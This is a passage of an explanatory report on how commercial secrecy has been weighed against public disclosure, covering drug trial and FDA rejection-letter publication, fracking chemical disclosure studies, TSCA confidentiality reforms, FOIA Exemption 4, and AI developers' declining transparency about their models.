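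Drug companies were more likely to meet the deadline than universities and hospitals. The difference was larger in Europe, where Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that commercial sponsors had reported 68% of the trials due, and non-commercial sponsors 11%. Universities rarely have a product to protect from competitors. Much of the information is therefore missing because nobody had the time or incentive to post it, and a stricter test for trade secrets would not make it public.

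Publication has still improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 trials that the agency did not consider positive, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit half as much as they had the older drugs'. For the two newest drugs, the study found no bias.

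The sample is small and covers only how well the drugs work, not how safe they are. New rules probably account for much of the change, as Turner's team concludes, but antidepressant makers had also faced years of lawsuits and bad publicity and might have improved their reporting without the rules. Some of the old practices continued. Five unfavourable trials of one drug, vilazodone, never appeared in a journal. Two failed trials of another, desvenlafaxine, appeared only as a single success, in an analysis that pooled them and changed how it handled patients who dropped out. When Turner's team pooled the two trials with the original method, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. They could check this only because the FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs.

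Old trials also stay in use for a long time. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) were still examining how flawed historical trials affect estimates of which antidepressants help teenagers.

### Rejection letters

The FDA's published reviews covered drugs it had approved. When the agency decides that it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For decades it treated these letters as confidential, so companies could describe the rejection as they liked. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, notes that the FDA would not even confirm that an unapproved drug's application existed.

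In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for not approving the drugs, or 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, but only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

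In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, later said that the obstacle was the staff needed to redact them, not objections from industry. Commissioner Marty Makary revived the idea in 2025. In July the agency posted more than 200 letters, but they all concerned drugs it later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). In September the FDA released 89 more, for applications that were pending or withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them.

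According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025), Makary conceded that commercial information belongs to the applicant, but argued that "the deliberations of agency scientists" do not. This is a good reason to publish the agency's conclusions, but a weaker one to publish the company data quoted in a letter to support them.

On 20 April 2026 a law firm, acting for a drug company it did not name, petitioned the FDA to stop publishing letters about unapproved applications. Dickos and Butler (2026) summarise the petition in *CRL Release Update*. Of 127 such letters, at least 36 concerned applications that nobody had publicly acknowledged. The firm argued that competitors could freely use advice that the applicant had spent months and a great deal of money to obtain, and that an unfavourable letter might deter the investors a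 company needs to fix the problem. It did not accuse the agency of having published a trade secret, but said that doing so would be a taking.

The takings argument is stronger here than it was for Monsanto's oldest data. The FDA states in its regulations that it will not disclose the existence of an unacknowledged application. This looks more like the promise Congress made to pesticide companies in 1972 than like the absence of any promise before then. Changing the regulation would largely solve the problem for future applications. The government said in July 2026 that it would propose such a change in October, according to BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026).

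The FDA paused publication of its drug rejection letters in April, then posted 14 of them on 10 July, days after confirming the pause, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). In early October the agency repeated its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). By 12 November Makary had left, and the agency appeared to have paused the letters again, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

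The petition's more modest request was to let companies see the proposed redactions before publication and object to them. The EMA already does this, and it seems fair if the agency sets a short deadline and makes the final decision. The agency would need more staff, which was Gottlieb's difficulty.

Even when a rejected drug is not on sale, people in trials of similar drugs may need to know why the FDA rejected it. FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the page that introduces the database, argues that the letters help other developers "avoid blind alleys". The petition treats this as an admission that competitors benefit, and they do. But the volunteers in their trials benefit too. If a letter reports that a drug damaged patients' livers, a rival with a similar compound can stop its trial or watch its volunteers more closely, and the volunteers can decide whether to stay. The first company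 loses some of its lead, but it has no good claim to a lead that depends on exposing other people to a risk it already knows about.

If a letter instead objects to how a factory filters its ingredients, a general description of the problem would usually tell patients enough, and the details could stay secret. EU law already requires regulators to publish their refusals of new drugs and the reasons for them.

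## 2010 onward: fracking fluids and the measured costs and benefits of disclosure

When a gas company publishes the formula for its fracking fluid, rivals can use it without permission. Drug companies have more protection when they publish their trials, because regulators usually stop rivals from using those trials to win approval. Fracking is also one of the few cases in which researchers have measured both what competitors gained from disclosure and how the public benefited.

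In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals into deep rock at a pressure high enough to crack it and release oil or gas. The sand holds the cracks open, and the chemicals reduce friction, kill bacteria and prevent corrosion. Chemicals make up only 0.5% to 2% of the fluid (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024, *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*). But a typical job in 2022 used 16 million gallons of water, so even 0.5% is roughly 80,000 gallons of chemicals.

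Companies seldom patented their fracking fluids, and they wanted to keep the recipes secret because a better fluid can release more gas. Neighbours wanted to know what might get into their water, but federal law did little to help them because Congress in 2005 exempted fracking without diesel fuel from the drinking-water rules on underground injection. *An Environmental FOIA*, a law review article, describes a massive fire at an Ohio well and argues that the state could not properly evaluate the danger to residents because Halliburton, a drilling services company, had kept its chemicals secret.

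### What the states required

In 2010, Wyoming became the first state to require companies to report fracking chemicals. By the middle of the decade, 28 states required reporting, and 23 of them directed companies to a website called FracFocus, according to *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016). Industry and state regulators had developed the site when federal regulation seemed possible, as *The Private Role in Public Fracturing Disclosure and Regulation* (Wiseman, 2013) recounts, and states later wrote it into their own rules.

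A well's operator typically has 30 to 120 days to file a form listing the well's location, the dates of the job, the volume of water, and each chemical's name, registry number and maximum concentration. If the operator claims a chemical as a trade secret, it replaces the name and number with a word such as "proprietary" but usually still reports the amount. Most states require little evidence for these claims. Montana, however, passed a law in 2017 that requires substantiation for each one, according to The Daily Climate's *Fix trade secret law to protect precious water from fracking*.

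### How often companies withheld ingredients

EPA found at least one confidential chemical on 70% of the more than 39,000 early FracFocus forms it analysed, Inside Climate News reported in *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says*. Companies had withheld 11% of all ingredients. Konschnik and Dayalu then examined 96,449 forms and found that this rate had risen to 16.5% for 2013 to April 2015, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*. Konschnik had expected companies to grow more comfortable with disclosure.

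They also found that withholding was more than 75% lower when companies listed their chemicals without saying which product each came from. Halliburton, for example, sells a corrosion inhibitor called HAI-404M. A traditional form names the product and lists its ingredients beneath it, which helps a rival to copy it. When a company reports by system instead, the form lists the products separately from all the chemicals in the well. A neighbour can still see that the fluid contains methanol, but a rival can't easily tell which product the methanol comes from.

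FracFocus made this format the default in 2016. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, compared the share of forms that withheld at least one ingredient:

| Period | Traditional forms | Forms reporting by system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change of default | 91% | 56% |
| July to September 2016 | 93% | 76% |
| October to December 2018 | 85% | 88% |

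The new format's early advantage probably came largely from the kind of company that chose it. Only about 1% of the earlier forms used the format, and the companies that chose it may have been more willing to disclose anyway. But Trickey and colleagues counted a form with one secret the same as a form with dozens, so the format may still have reduced the number of secrets per form.

California and Virginia were the only states where every form used the new format, which lists chemicals separately from products. Companies withheld something on 49% of the Virginia forms but on none of the 370 from California, probably because California requires companies to give the state every chemical's identity even if they claim a trade secret. The format makes such a rule less harmful to companies, but on its own it gives them little reason to stop claiming secrets.

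Nationally, the share of forms with a secret ingredient rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022, according to Underhill and colleagues, who did not count invalid entries as secrets. The weight of secret material roughly quadrupled, to 2.96 billion pounds a year. Much of the increase came from larger jobs and from companies claiming secrecy for their sand and its substitutes, so the amount of secret toxic material did not necessarily quadruple.

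### Are the secrets genuine?

A company protecting a recipe from competitors should withhold the same ingredients whether or not anyone is testing the water nearby. Jiang (2024), in *Comply or Explain*, used this idea to look for false claims of trade secrecy. Among publicly traded companies unlikely to have valuable recipes of their own, the withholding rate was 6.2 percentage points lower at wells near a water monitor, a drop equal to about 37% of the average rate. He found no strong evidence that companies likely to have such recipes also withheld less near monitors.

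A rival cannot learn anything about the recipe from the monitor, so fear of competitors does not explain the difference well. A company that expects someone to detect its chemicals has less to gain from hiding them, and may also fear getting caught in a false claim. Jiang's results depend on whether he identified the innovative companies correctly. But the effect was stronger in states with stricter rules for claiming secrecy, which suggests asking for evidence discourages weak claims.

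In 2014, Wyoming's Supreme Court had considered who should provide that evidence. Environmental groups had asked the state's Oil and Gas Conservation Commission for the names of secret chemicals, and its supervisor had refused. A lower court sided with the commission in 2013, accepting that even a single ingredient could be a trade secret, according to ELR's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil & Gas Conservation Commission* (2013).

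The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It put the burden of justifying secrecy on the commission, as Mazan (2014) explained, and told judges to decide for themselves whether a chemical was a trade secret instead of checking only that the commission had been reasonable. They also had to use the federal Freedom of Information Act's definition, which is narrower than the Restatement's and excludes facts that merely give a company some advantage. To qualify, a formula, process or similar know-how must result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to making a product.

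The regulator formally bore the burden of proof, but most of the evidence was available only to the companies. The court did not order the commission to publish any chemical names. In a later settlement, the commission agreed to require "substantially greater factual support" for secrecy claims, according to *Wyoming to Strengthen Fracking Chemical Disclosure in Response to Citizen Pressure*, a statement by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represented the groups. *Pyrrhic Victory For Parties Seeking Fracking Fluid Disclosures*, a commentary by the law firm Orrick, questioned whether the groups had won much.

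### What competitors learned

Researchers had an unusual chance in Pennsylvania to measure what competitors gain from disclosure. From February 2011, companies had to file their fracking fluid recipes with the state, but reading the paper copies required an appointment booked weeks ahead, and electronic copies could take 18 months or more to appear. In April 2012 the state required companies to use the online registry FracFocus instead. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Viewing?*, collected recipes from both sources for 4,862 wells. Because they knew when each recipe went online, they could compare recipes that were already visible to rivals with recipes that were not.

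For each pair of wells, the researchers calculated a similarity score from 0 (no chemicals in common) to 1 (indistinguishable recipes):

similarity = AB / (A + B − AB)

Here A is the share of the first well's recipe, by concentration, that consists of chemicals also used in the second well, and B is the corresponding share for the second well. If both shares are 80%, the score is 0.64 / 0.96, or about 0.67.

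Wells drilled by different companies typically scored just under 0.5. The score was only 0.009 to 0.013 higher when the second company could see the first company's recipe, so on average companies hardly copied one another.

Copying the most productive companies was linked to larger gains. The researchers built an index of how closely each well's recipe matched those of other companies, giving more weight to the more productive ones. They report that doubling this index was associated with 7.6% more gas per foot of well in the first six months, although their equation implies closer to 5%. The index varied widely, so the predicted differences could be large. For an otherwise average well drilled by the company Hunt in north-eastern Pennsylvania, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the index raised predicted output by 29%.

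Similarity to recipes not yet disclosed had no detectable relationship with output. This suggests that the companies learned something from the forms. But the result is puzzling, because the same chemicals should work equally well whether a company copied them or chose them by chance. The researchers suggest that the forms also helped companies match a recipe to the right kind of rock. Companies that studied their rivals closely may also have been better at other parts of the job, and the researchers don't claim to prove that copying caused the extra output.

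Disclosure might also discourage companies from developing new recipes. Fetter and colleagues classed a well as an experiment if its recipe did not belong to any cluster of similar recipes among the previous 1,000 wells. Experiments fell from 6.6% of wells before April 2012 to 3.8% afterwards. The share fell from 10.3% to 3.5% among the most productive quarter of companies, whose experiments rivals copied most often after disclosure.

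This is the best evidence that disclosure harmed innovation, but it is weak. It covers only seven months before the change, with 38 experiments in total, and lacks a comparison with a state that kept recipes secret. Companies may also experiment less as they learn what works. Among the least productive companies, experiments fell from 7.4% to 1% of wells, even though nobody copied their experiments before or after disclosure. Fear of imitation can't easily explain that decline, though these companies may have found it cheaper to copy others than to experiment.

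The trade-secret exemption also meant that the researchers could compare only the chemicals that companies disclosed, so a new recipe based on a secret ingredient might have looked ordinary. Companies may have kept their most valuable ingredients off the forms, in which case full disclosure would have cost them more than partial disclosure.

A copier's gain also isn't the same as the original company's loss. Gas sells at a market price, so a company whose rival drills a better well doesn't lose customers as a solvent manufacturer might. It may lose an advantage in bidding for land or attracting investors, but the study doesn't measure this. The study also leaves out the profits of suppliers such as Halliburton, which sell the additives and could lose sales if another supplier copied their products. It shows that the recipes had commercial value, but not how much their owners lost or whether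 society lost more from fewer experiments than it gained from the spread of better recipes.

### What happened to the water

Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied the benefits of disclosure using 325,351 measurements of rivers, lakes and streams in 16 states between 2006 and 2019. They tracked chloride, barium, strontium and bromide, which occur in high concentrations in the salty water that comes up from fracked wells.

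The researchers compare changes in watersheds, the areas that drain to a common outlet, with and without fracking. If salt levels fell by 12% in watersheds with fracking after a disclosure rule took effect, but also fell by 2% in nearby watersheds without fracking, they would attribute roughly the 10-point difference to the rule. The 16 states introduced their rules on different dates, so a single national change is less likely to explain the results.

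Salt concentrations fell by 9% to 14% more in the watersheds with fracking. The decline was statistically significant for chloride, barium and strontium but generally not for bromide. Salt levels normally rise three to six months after drilling begins, when a well brings up large amounts of waste water, and that rise shrank by 22%. Spills and similar incidents also became 5% to 6% less likely in the four states with suitable records. The researchers found no significant improvement in watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover.

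This evidence is stronger than that from studies of the Toxics Release Inventory, because it includes water measurements from before disclosure and does not rely on companies' own figures. Its main weakness is that states chose when to adopt the rules, perhaps in response to public concern that was already making companies more careful. The researchers tested for this and for the effects of other new drilling regulations, and neither seemed to explain the results, but such tests can't rule out every other cause. The earlier concentrations were also well below toxic limits, so the study does not show that disclosure prevented illness.

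The salts come from the rock, so changing the fracking chemicals would not have reduced them. Companies seem instead to have handled their waste water more carefully because more people were watching. After the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in places with a local newspaper or environmental group.

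The public therefore probably did not need to know every secret ingredient to get this benefit. Improvements were somewhat larger in states where trade-secret claims were harder to make, but the difference was not statistically significant. The forms also listed who was drilling, where and when, and the study cannot separate the effect of those facts from the effect of the chemical names. The names still matter for other purposes, such as deciding which chemicals to test a well for after a spill.

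### Would other industries lose as much?

When Pennsylvania's gas companies disclosed the ingredients of their fracking fluids, rivals could also see how well each mixture worked, because the state already published how much gas each well produced. An ingredient list would usually tell competitors less in an industry that keeps its results private.

Other features of fracking could make the harm from disclosure smaller than in other industries. Companies drill many wells and can try a new mixture on one of them. A drug company must pay for large trials before it learns whether a product works, so immediate copying would deter it more. A manufacturer with a single successful formula could also lose most of its customers to a copy. The 7.6% figure for output and the fall in experiments therefore cannot predict the cost of disclosure in such industries.

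The benefits may not carry over either. People who live near a fracking site can photograph a spill, join a local group or protest at the gate. People exposed to a chemical in a household product may live far apart and never learn that they share a problem, so publishing the same information might put much less pressure on the manufacturer.

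## 2016 to 2026: US chemical law makes confidentiality claims expire

People exposed to a chemical in paint or a cleaning product mostly depend on EPA to find out whether it is dangerous. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), EPA collects information about industrial chemicals, including many used in household products. For forty years companies could claim most of that information as confidential without giving a reason, and the claims did not expire. Congress changed both rules in June 2016, and the first claims made under the new law began to expire ten years later.

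### Claims that EPA rarely checked

A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The notice includes the chemical's molecular structure, expected uses and production volume, so that EPA can judge the risk. Under the 1976 law, a company could usually claim any of this as confidential just by marking it. No senior manager had to sign the claim, and the law set no penalty for a false one. If EPA doubted a claim, its staff had to go through a slow procedure to overturn it.

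The result was overclaiming, or claiming confidentiality for information that does not qualify. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the problem in *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). A consulting firm working for EPA had found in 1992 that more than 90% of the new-chemical notices it reviewed contained something marked confidential. EPA had also checked 351 health and safety studies and challenged the claims in 77, and the companies amended their claims in every case.

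One company had filed a draft study of how long-term work with certain chemicals affects people. The company claimed that its own name, the union's name, the plant sites and the chemicals were confidential, although the union already had the study. Other companies claimed confidentiality for information that had already appeared in newspapers or in the Toxics Release Inventory.

In 2005 GAO reported that about 95% of new-chemical notices contained a confidentiality claim. EPA was challenging about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. EPA picked claims that looked both doubtful and important, so the withdrawals don't show that nearly all claims were invalid. The 95% also includes notices with a single, justified claim. But with so few challenges across the industry, companies had little reason to limit their claims.

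EPA could not share confidential information with state officials, but for one study, companies and EPA cooperated to let Illinois regulators use TSCA data. The regulators found highly toxic substances that belonged in local emergency plans. They also found companies that appeared to have given EPA information they should also have given the state. Even federal officials avoided the confidential files, because EPA guarded them as strictly as national security documents classified "secret". Staff needed security clearances and had to discuss the chemicals in secure rooms.

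Chemical companies objected in the early 1990s that they supplied the data to help EPA regulate, not to inform the public. They also said that competitors could learn from a new chemical's name where a company's research was heading and when a product would be ready. That is a fair point about a chemical not yet on sale. Most of the companies and associations that commented nevertheless accepted that the industry made improper confidentiality claims, and in 2005 industry representatives told GAO they could accept a requirement to reassert claims after five years or more.

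### The 2016 reform, step by step

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which amended TSCA, adopted several changes that GAO had suggested in 1994. A confidentiality claim now goes through four stages.

1. **Certification.** The company states that it protects the information, that no other federal law requires its disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that rivals could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering.
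2. **Substantiation.** The company files its reasons with the claim. Some kinds of information are exempt, including manufacturing processes, customers' names, exact production volumes and the names of chemicals not yet on the market.
3. **Review.** Within 90 days, EPA must rule on every claim to hide the name of a chemical that is on the market, and on at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation. EPA meets the second requirement by reviewing every fourth submission.
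4. **Expiry.** Protection ends after ten years unless the company justifies an extension of up to ten more. It can ask for any number of extensions. Claims that are exempt from substantiation do not expire.

If EPA accepts that a chemical's name is secret, the public list of chemicals gives only a generic name. EPA must also assign the chemical a unique identifier and attach it to everything relevant in its files. A scientist can then see that two studies concern the same substance without knowing which substance it is.

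The certification doesn't cover how dangerous the chemical is, but other parts of the law take danger into account. Companies generally can't keep health and safety studies of marketed chemicals confidential, except for details that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. The 1976 law had a similar rule, which EPA struggled to enforce. EPA must also disclose confidential information if it finds that disclosure is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk.

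The reform also introduced tiered disclosure. States can obtain confidential information to administer or enforce their own laws if they agree to protect it. Doctors and nurses treating a patient can get the information on much the same terms as under EPCRA. In an emergency, poison control centres and first responders such as firefighters can also get it on request and sign a confidentiality agreement later. A fire crew can therefore learn a secret chemical name that EPCRA lets a plant leave off its inventory. But the crew has to know that EPA holds the name, and it has little time to ask during a fire.

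Companies may resist even limited disclosure. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued EPA in 2020, and a judge in the case ordered the agency to hand over about 84 complete new-chemical notices by 23 March 2026. A protective order would have limited who could see them. Ten days before the deadline, the chemical company Arkema sued to stop the release of its notices, arguing that the order was too broad and its protections too weak, according to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026). EPA missed the deadline and asked the judge to suspend the order.

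### What the reviews found

EPA's first reviews rejected very few confidentiality claims. National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* gives the early results, and EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives results up to April 2025.

| EPA's decision | Early reviews | Reviews to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 523 (91%) | 6,483 (61%) |
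| Some approved, some denied | 34 (6%) | 1,168 (11%) |
| All reviewed claims denied | 15 (3%), of which 10 were still open to appeal | 3,042 (28%) |
| Total | 572 | 10,693 |

The Environmental Defense Fund complained about the early decisions. EPA had explained 608 approvals with the same sentence, stating only that the submission met the law's requirements and that the company had adequately supported its claims. Outsiders could not tell what kind of information EPA had agreed to keep secret, unless it was a chemical's name.

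The two columns are not strictly comparable. Since August 2021 EPA has counted each chemical in a joint submission as a separate case, so one weak submission can produce many denials. EPA can also deny a claim because the company explained it badly, even if the information would be valuable to rivals. Still, at least one claim failed in 39% of the cases EPA had decided, and companies knew they had to give reasons that EPA might check.

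In 2017 EPA tried to drop part of the test in a rule for companies that wanted to keep existing names secret on its list of chemicals. The draft would have required companies to say whether the substance left the site in a product, waste water or emissions, and whether someone could identify it by analysing the product. EPA left every question about reverse engineering out of the final rule. At the time, about 18,000 of the 86,000 listed chemicals had secret names.

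The Environmental Defense Fund challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. EPA said it had left out one of the law's requirements because it wanted to be more succinct. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), Judge Patricia Millett wrote that succinctness "does not mean no words at all" and held that EPA could not remove a requirement that Congress had written into the law.

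The court rejected the group's other arguments. It let any company that makes or processes a chemical maintain an existing secrecy claim, even if another company first made the claim. A chemical's name can therefore stay secret after the original claimant no longer cares about protecting it.

In 2023 EPA issued a broader rule on how companies must make and defend confidentiality claims, and both the Environmental Defense Fund and the chemical industry sued. The Environmental Defense Fund argued that the rule defined a "health and safety study" too narrowly, according to Justia's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2024). The definition matters because companies can keep much less of a document confidential if it counts as such a study. The court rejected the group's challenge in December 2024 and sided with the chemical industry on a separate point, as Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Confidentiality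 Protections Upheld by D.C. Circuit Court* reports.

That point concerned companies that use a secret chemical but know it only by an EPA code number. The rule required these companies to claim confidentiality for the chemical's name when they filed reports, and if they didn't, the manufacturer could lose its secret. The court struck down this requirement. It would have been hard to defend on the merits, since a company that doesn't know a chemical's name can't explain why the name should stay secret.

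### The first claims expire

Suppose the solvent company first claimed the name of a new ingredient on 1 March 2017, and EPA approved the claim. Protection expires on 1 March 2027. EPA has to warn the company by 31 December 2026, and the company has to request an extension by 30 January 2027. EPA then has 30 days to decide. If a second manufacturer claimed the same name in 2022, its protection also expires on 1 March 2027, because EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) sets a single date for each chemical's name.

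EPA published its first list of expiring confidentiality claims on 23 April 2026. The list had 294 entries from submissions made between June and August 2016, according to Wiley Rein's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). Some of the entries came from reports that companies must file when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. The earliest claims ran out on 22 June, so companies had until 22 May to ask for more time. EPA expects several thousand submissions to reach their expiry dates by the end of 2027, according to Steptoe.

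Steptoe reports that officials described themselves as "scrambling" to prepare the online system, and that companies worried that they would miss notices because the employees who filed the original claims had left. In late May, EPA was still working to remove submissions that were not due to expire from its lists. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that claims had begun to lapse by mid-year, but it is not yet clear how many companies obtained extensions or how much information became public.

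Two features weaken the time limit. According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a company that wants to extend a claim for anything except a chemical's name can ask EPA to rely on the reasons the company gave ten years earlier. This saves paperwork, but the purpose of an expiry date is to check whether those reasons still hold. Also, although protection ends if the company doesn't request an extension, the information stays secret if EPA sends its warning late or doesn't finish its review on time.

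Still, the time limit should make later disclosure legally easier. Companies that have filed confidentiality claims since June 2016 knew when they filed that protection would normally end after ten years, so under *Monsanto* they would have little basis for calling publication after it ends a taking.

### The Freedom of Information Act drops its harm test

Most federal agencies have no detailed law like TSCA for testing secrecy claims. When someone requests a company's records under the Freedom of Information Act, these agencies apply Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, courts generally required an agency to show that disclosure was likely to substantially harm the company's competitive position. As Greenberg Traurig's *US Supreme Court Broadens FOIA Exemption 4 for Confidential Materials* explains, this test came from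 a 1974 appeals-court decision, not from the Act.

The Supreme Court abandoned the test in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received from food stamps. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court held six to three that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

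This test depends on how a company treats its information, not on what a rival could do with it. Companies habitually keep embarrassing safety records private, so such a record could qualify as easily as a recipe. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, would have required that disclosure cause genuine, though not necessarily substantial, harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

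An amendment from June 2016 restores some of what the decision removed. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The amendment did not apply to the newspaper's request, which was older. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York applied it to a journalist's request for FDA records on eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug. The court held that the protected interest is the company's commercial or financial interest in the information, and found enough likely harm to keep the records secret.

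The amendment therefore requires agencies to show harm, but the harm need not be substantial. "Commercial interest" may also be broader than competition, and could perhaps include the sales a company loses when customers learn that its product is dangerous. Government lawyers have argued for an even narrower reading of the amendment, saying that the Trade Secrets Act already forbids officials to release anything covered by Exemption 4. If courts accepted that, agencies would never have to show foreseeable harm for those records.

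TSCA avoids most of this dispute because its text still requires companies to certify substantial competitive harm. A solvent manufacturer may therefore have to give a stronger reason for hiding a chemical's name from the public than another company would need to hide a safety record held by a different agency.

### What discouraged overclaiming, and at what cost

The best evidence on what discourages overclaiming still comes from the 1992 study for EPA, which compared information that companies had filed under TSCA with nearly identical information filed under EPCRA. Companies were far more likely to claim confidentiality under TSCA. The comparison can't show which of EPCRA's stricter rules mattered most, but it suggests that companies claim confidentiality less often when doing so takes more effort.

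EPA's early challenges support the same conclusion. Companies usually gave up their claims as soon as they were asked for a reason, which suggests that many had never had a good one. Asking for reasons at the start should stop such claims with less effort than challenging them later. The review figures since 2016 can't confirm this, because they leave out submissions in which a company decided against making a claim. They do show that requiring reasons isn't enough on its own, since EPA still rejected thousands of claims after reading the reasons given.

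Checking those reasons takes more staff time than EPA has had. In April 2025 about 7,400 cases were waiting for a decision, despite the 90-day deadline. Changes in EPA's statistics since October 2024 show that it received about 1,950 cases in six months and cleared about 1,440, of which only 464 needed a final ruling. EPA also postponed the deadline for reviewing older secret names by two years, to February 2026. Because of computer problems in 2024, it sent out only 254 of 520 final decisions on those names.

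Extension requests will add to the backlog, because EPA must review every one of them, not just a sample. At the pace of that winter, 1,000 requests a year would roughly double the number of rulings it has to make. Congress could pay for more reviewers or raise the fees that chemical companies already pay towards EPA's work under TSCA. Charging the companies seems fairer, since they are asking for the secrecy, and a fee for each claim would give them another reason to drop weak ones.

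## 2019 to 2025: AI developers publish less about their most capable models

A company that makes a new chemical must give EPA the chemical's molecular structure, even if it wants the structure kept secret. AI developers had almost no duties of this kind until 2025, so the public learned about AI models mainly from what the developers chose to publish. They published a good deal at first, but by 2023 several leading developers were withholding most details of how they built their best models.

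### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2019 it delayed releasing the full version of its GPT-2 model for some months because it feared misuse. Its 2020 paper on the next model, GPT-3, still described the model's size, design and training datasets.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with this practice. It covers exam results and risks at length, but gives few details of how the model was built beyond its general type, its use of public and licensed data, and a final stage of training on human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the dataset and the training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

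OpenAI also planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing those two concerns against the scientific value of openness. This would have been a form of tiered disclosure, but OpenAI did not say who the outsiders would be or when it would share the details.

A chart in the report shows that OpenAI accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would learn by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But the chart gives computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 needed. Some still tried to estimate GPT-4's scale from the chart. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) calculated that a model of the size the chart suggested would have needed about 28 trillion words and word fragments, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3, but nobody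 outside OpenAI could check this guess.

### Measuring what developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. Each company's score is based on 100 yes-or-no questions about what went into its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored each answer separately, and the companies could contest the results.

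| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches of public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by seven companies, researchers' searches for six | 41 | 95 |

The index itself caused part of the rise in 2024, because companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions when they filled in their reports.

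The 17-point drop in 2025 is a poor measure of how much less companies disclosed, partly because 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal information that a search would not find.

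Better evidence comes from specific facts that companies stopped disclosing. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. But IBM's score rose from 64 to 95.

Companies disclosed the least about the inputs to their models and the models' effects. On average, they earned 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their training data, 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it.

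A total score can be misleading about risk, because the index gives water consumption as much weight as a safety test. OpenAI scored only 35 and Anthropic, another leading developer, scored 46. Both got zero on computing power and the properties of their data, but 60% of the points on risks and 80% on measures to reduce them. IBM also risked less by disclosing information, because it put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, far less than developers spend on the most capable ones.

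Even so, companies disclosed much less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before releasing a model and published the results when they released it. Only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could lead to lawsuits.

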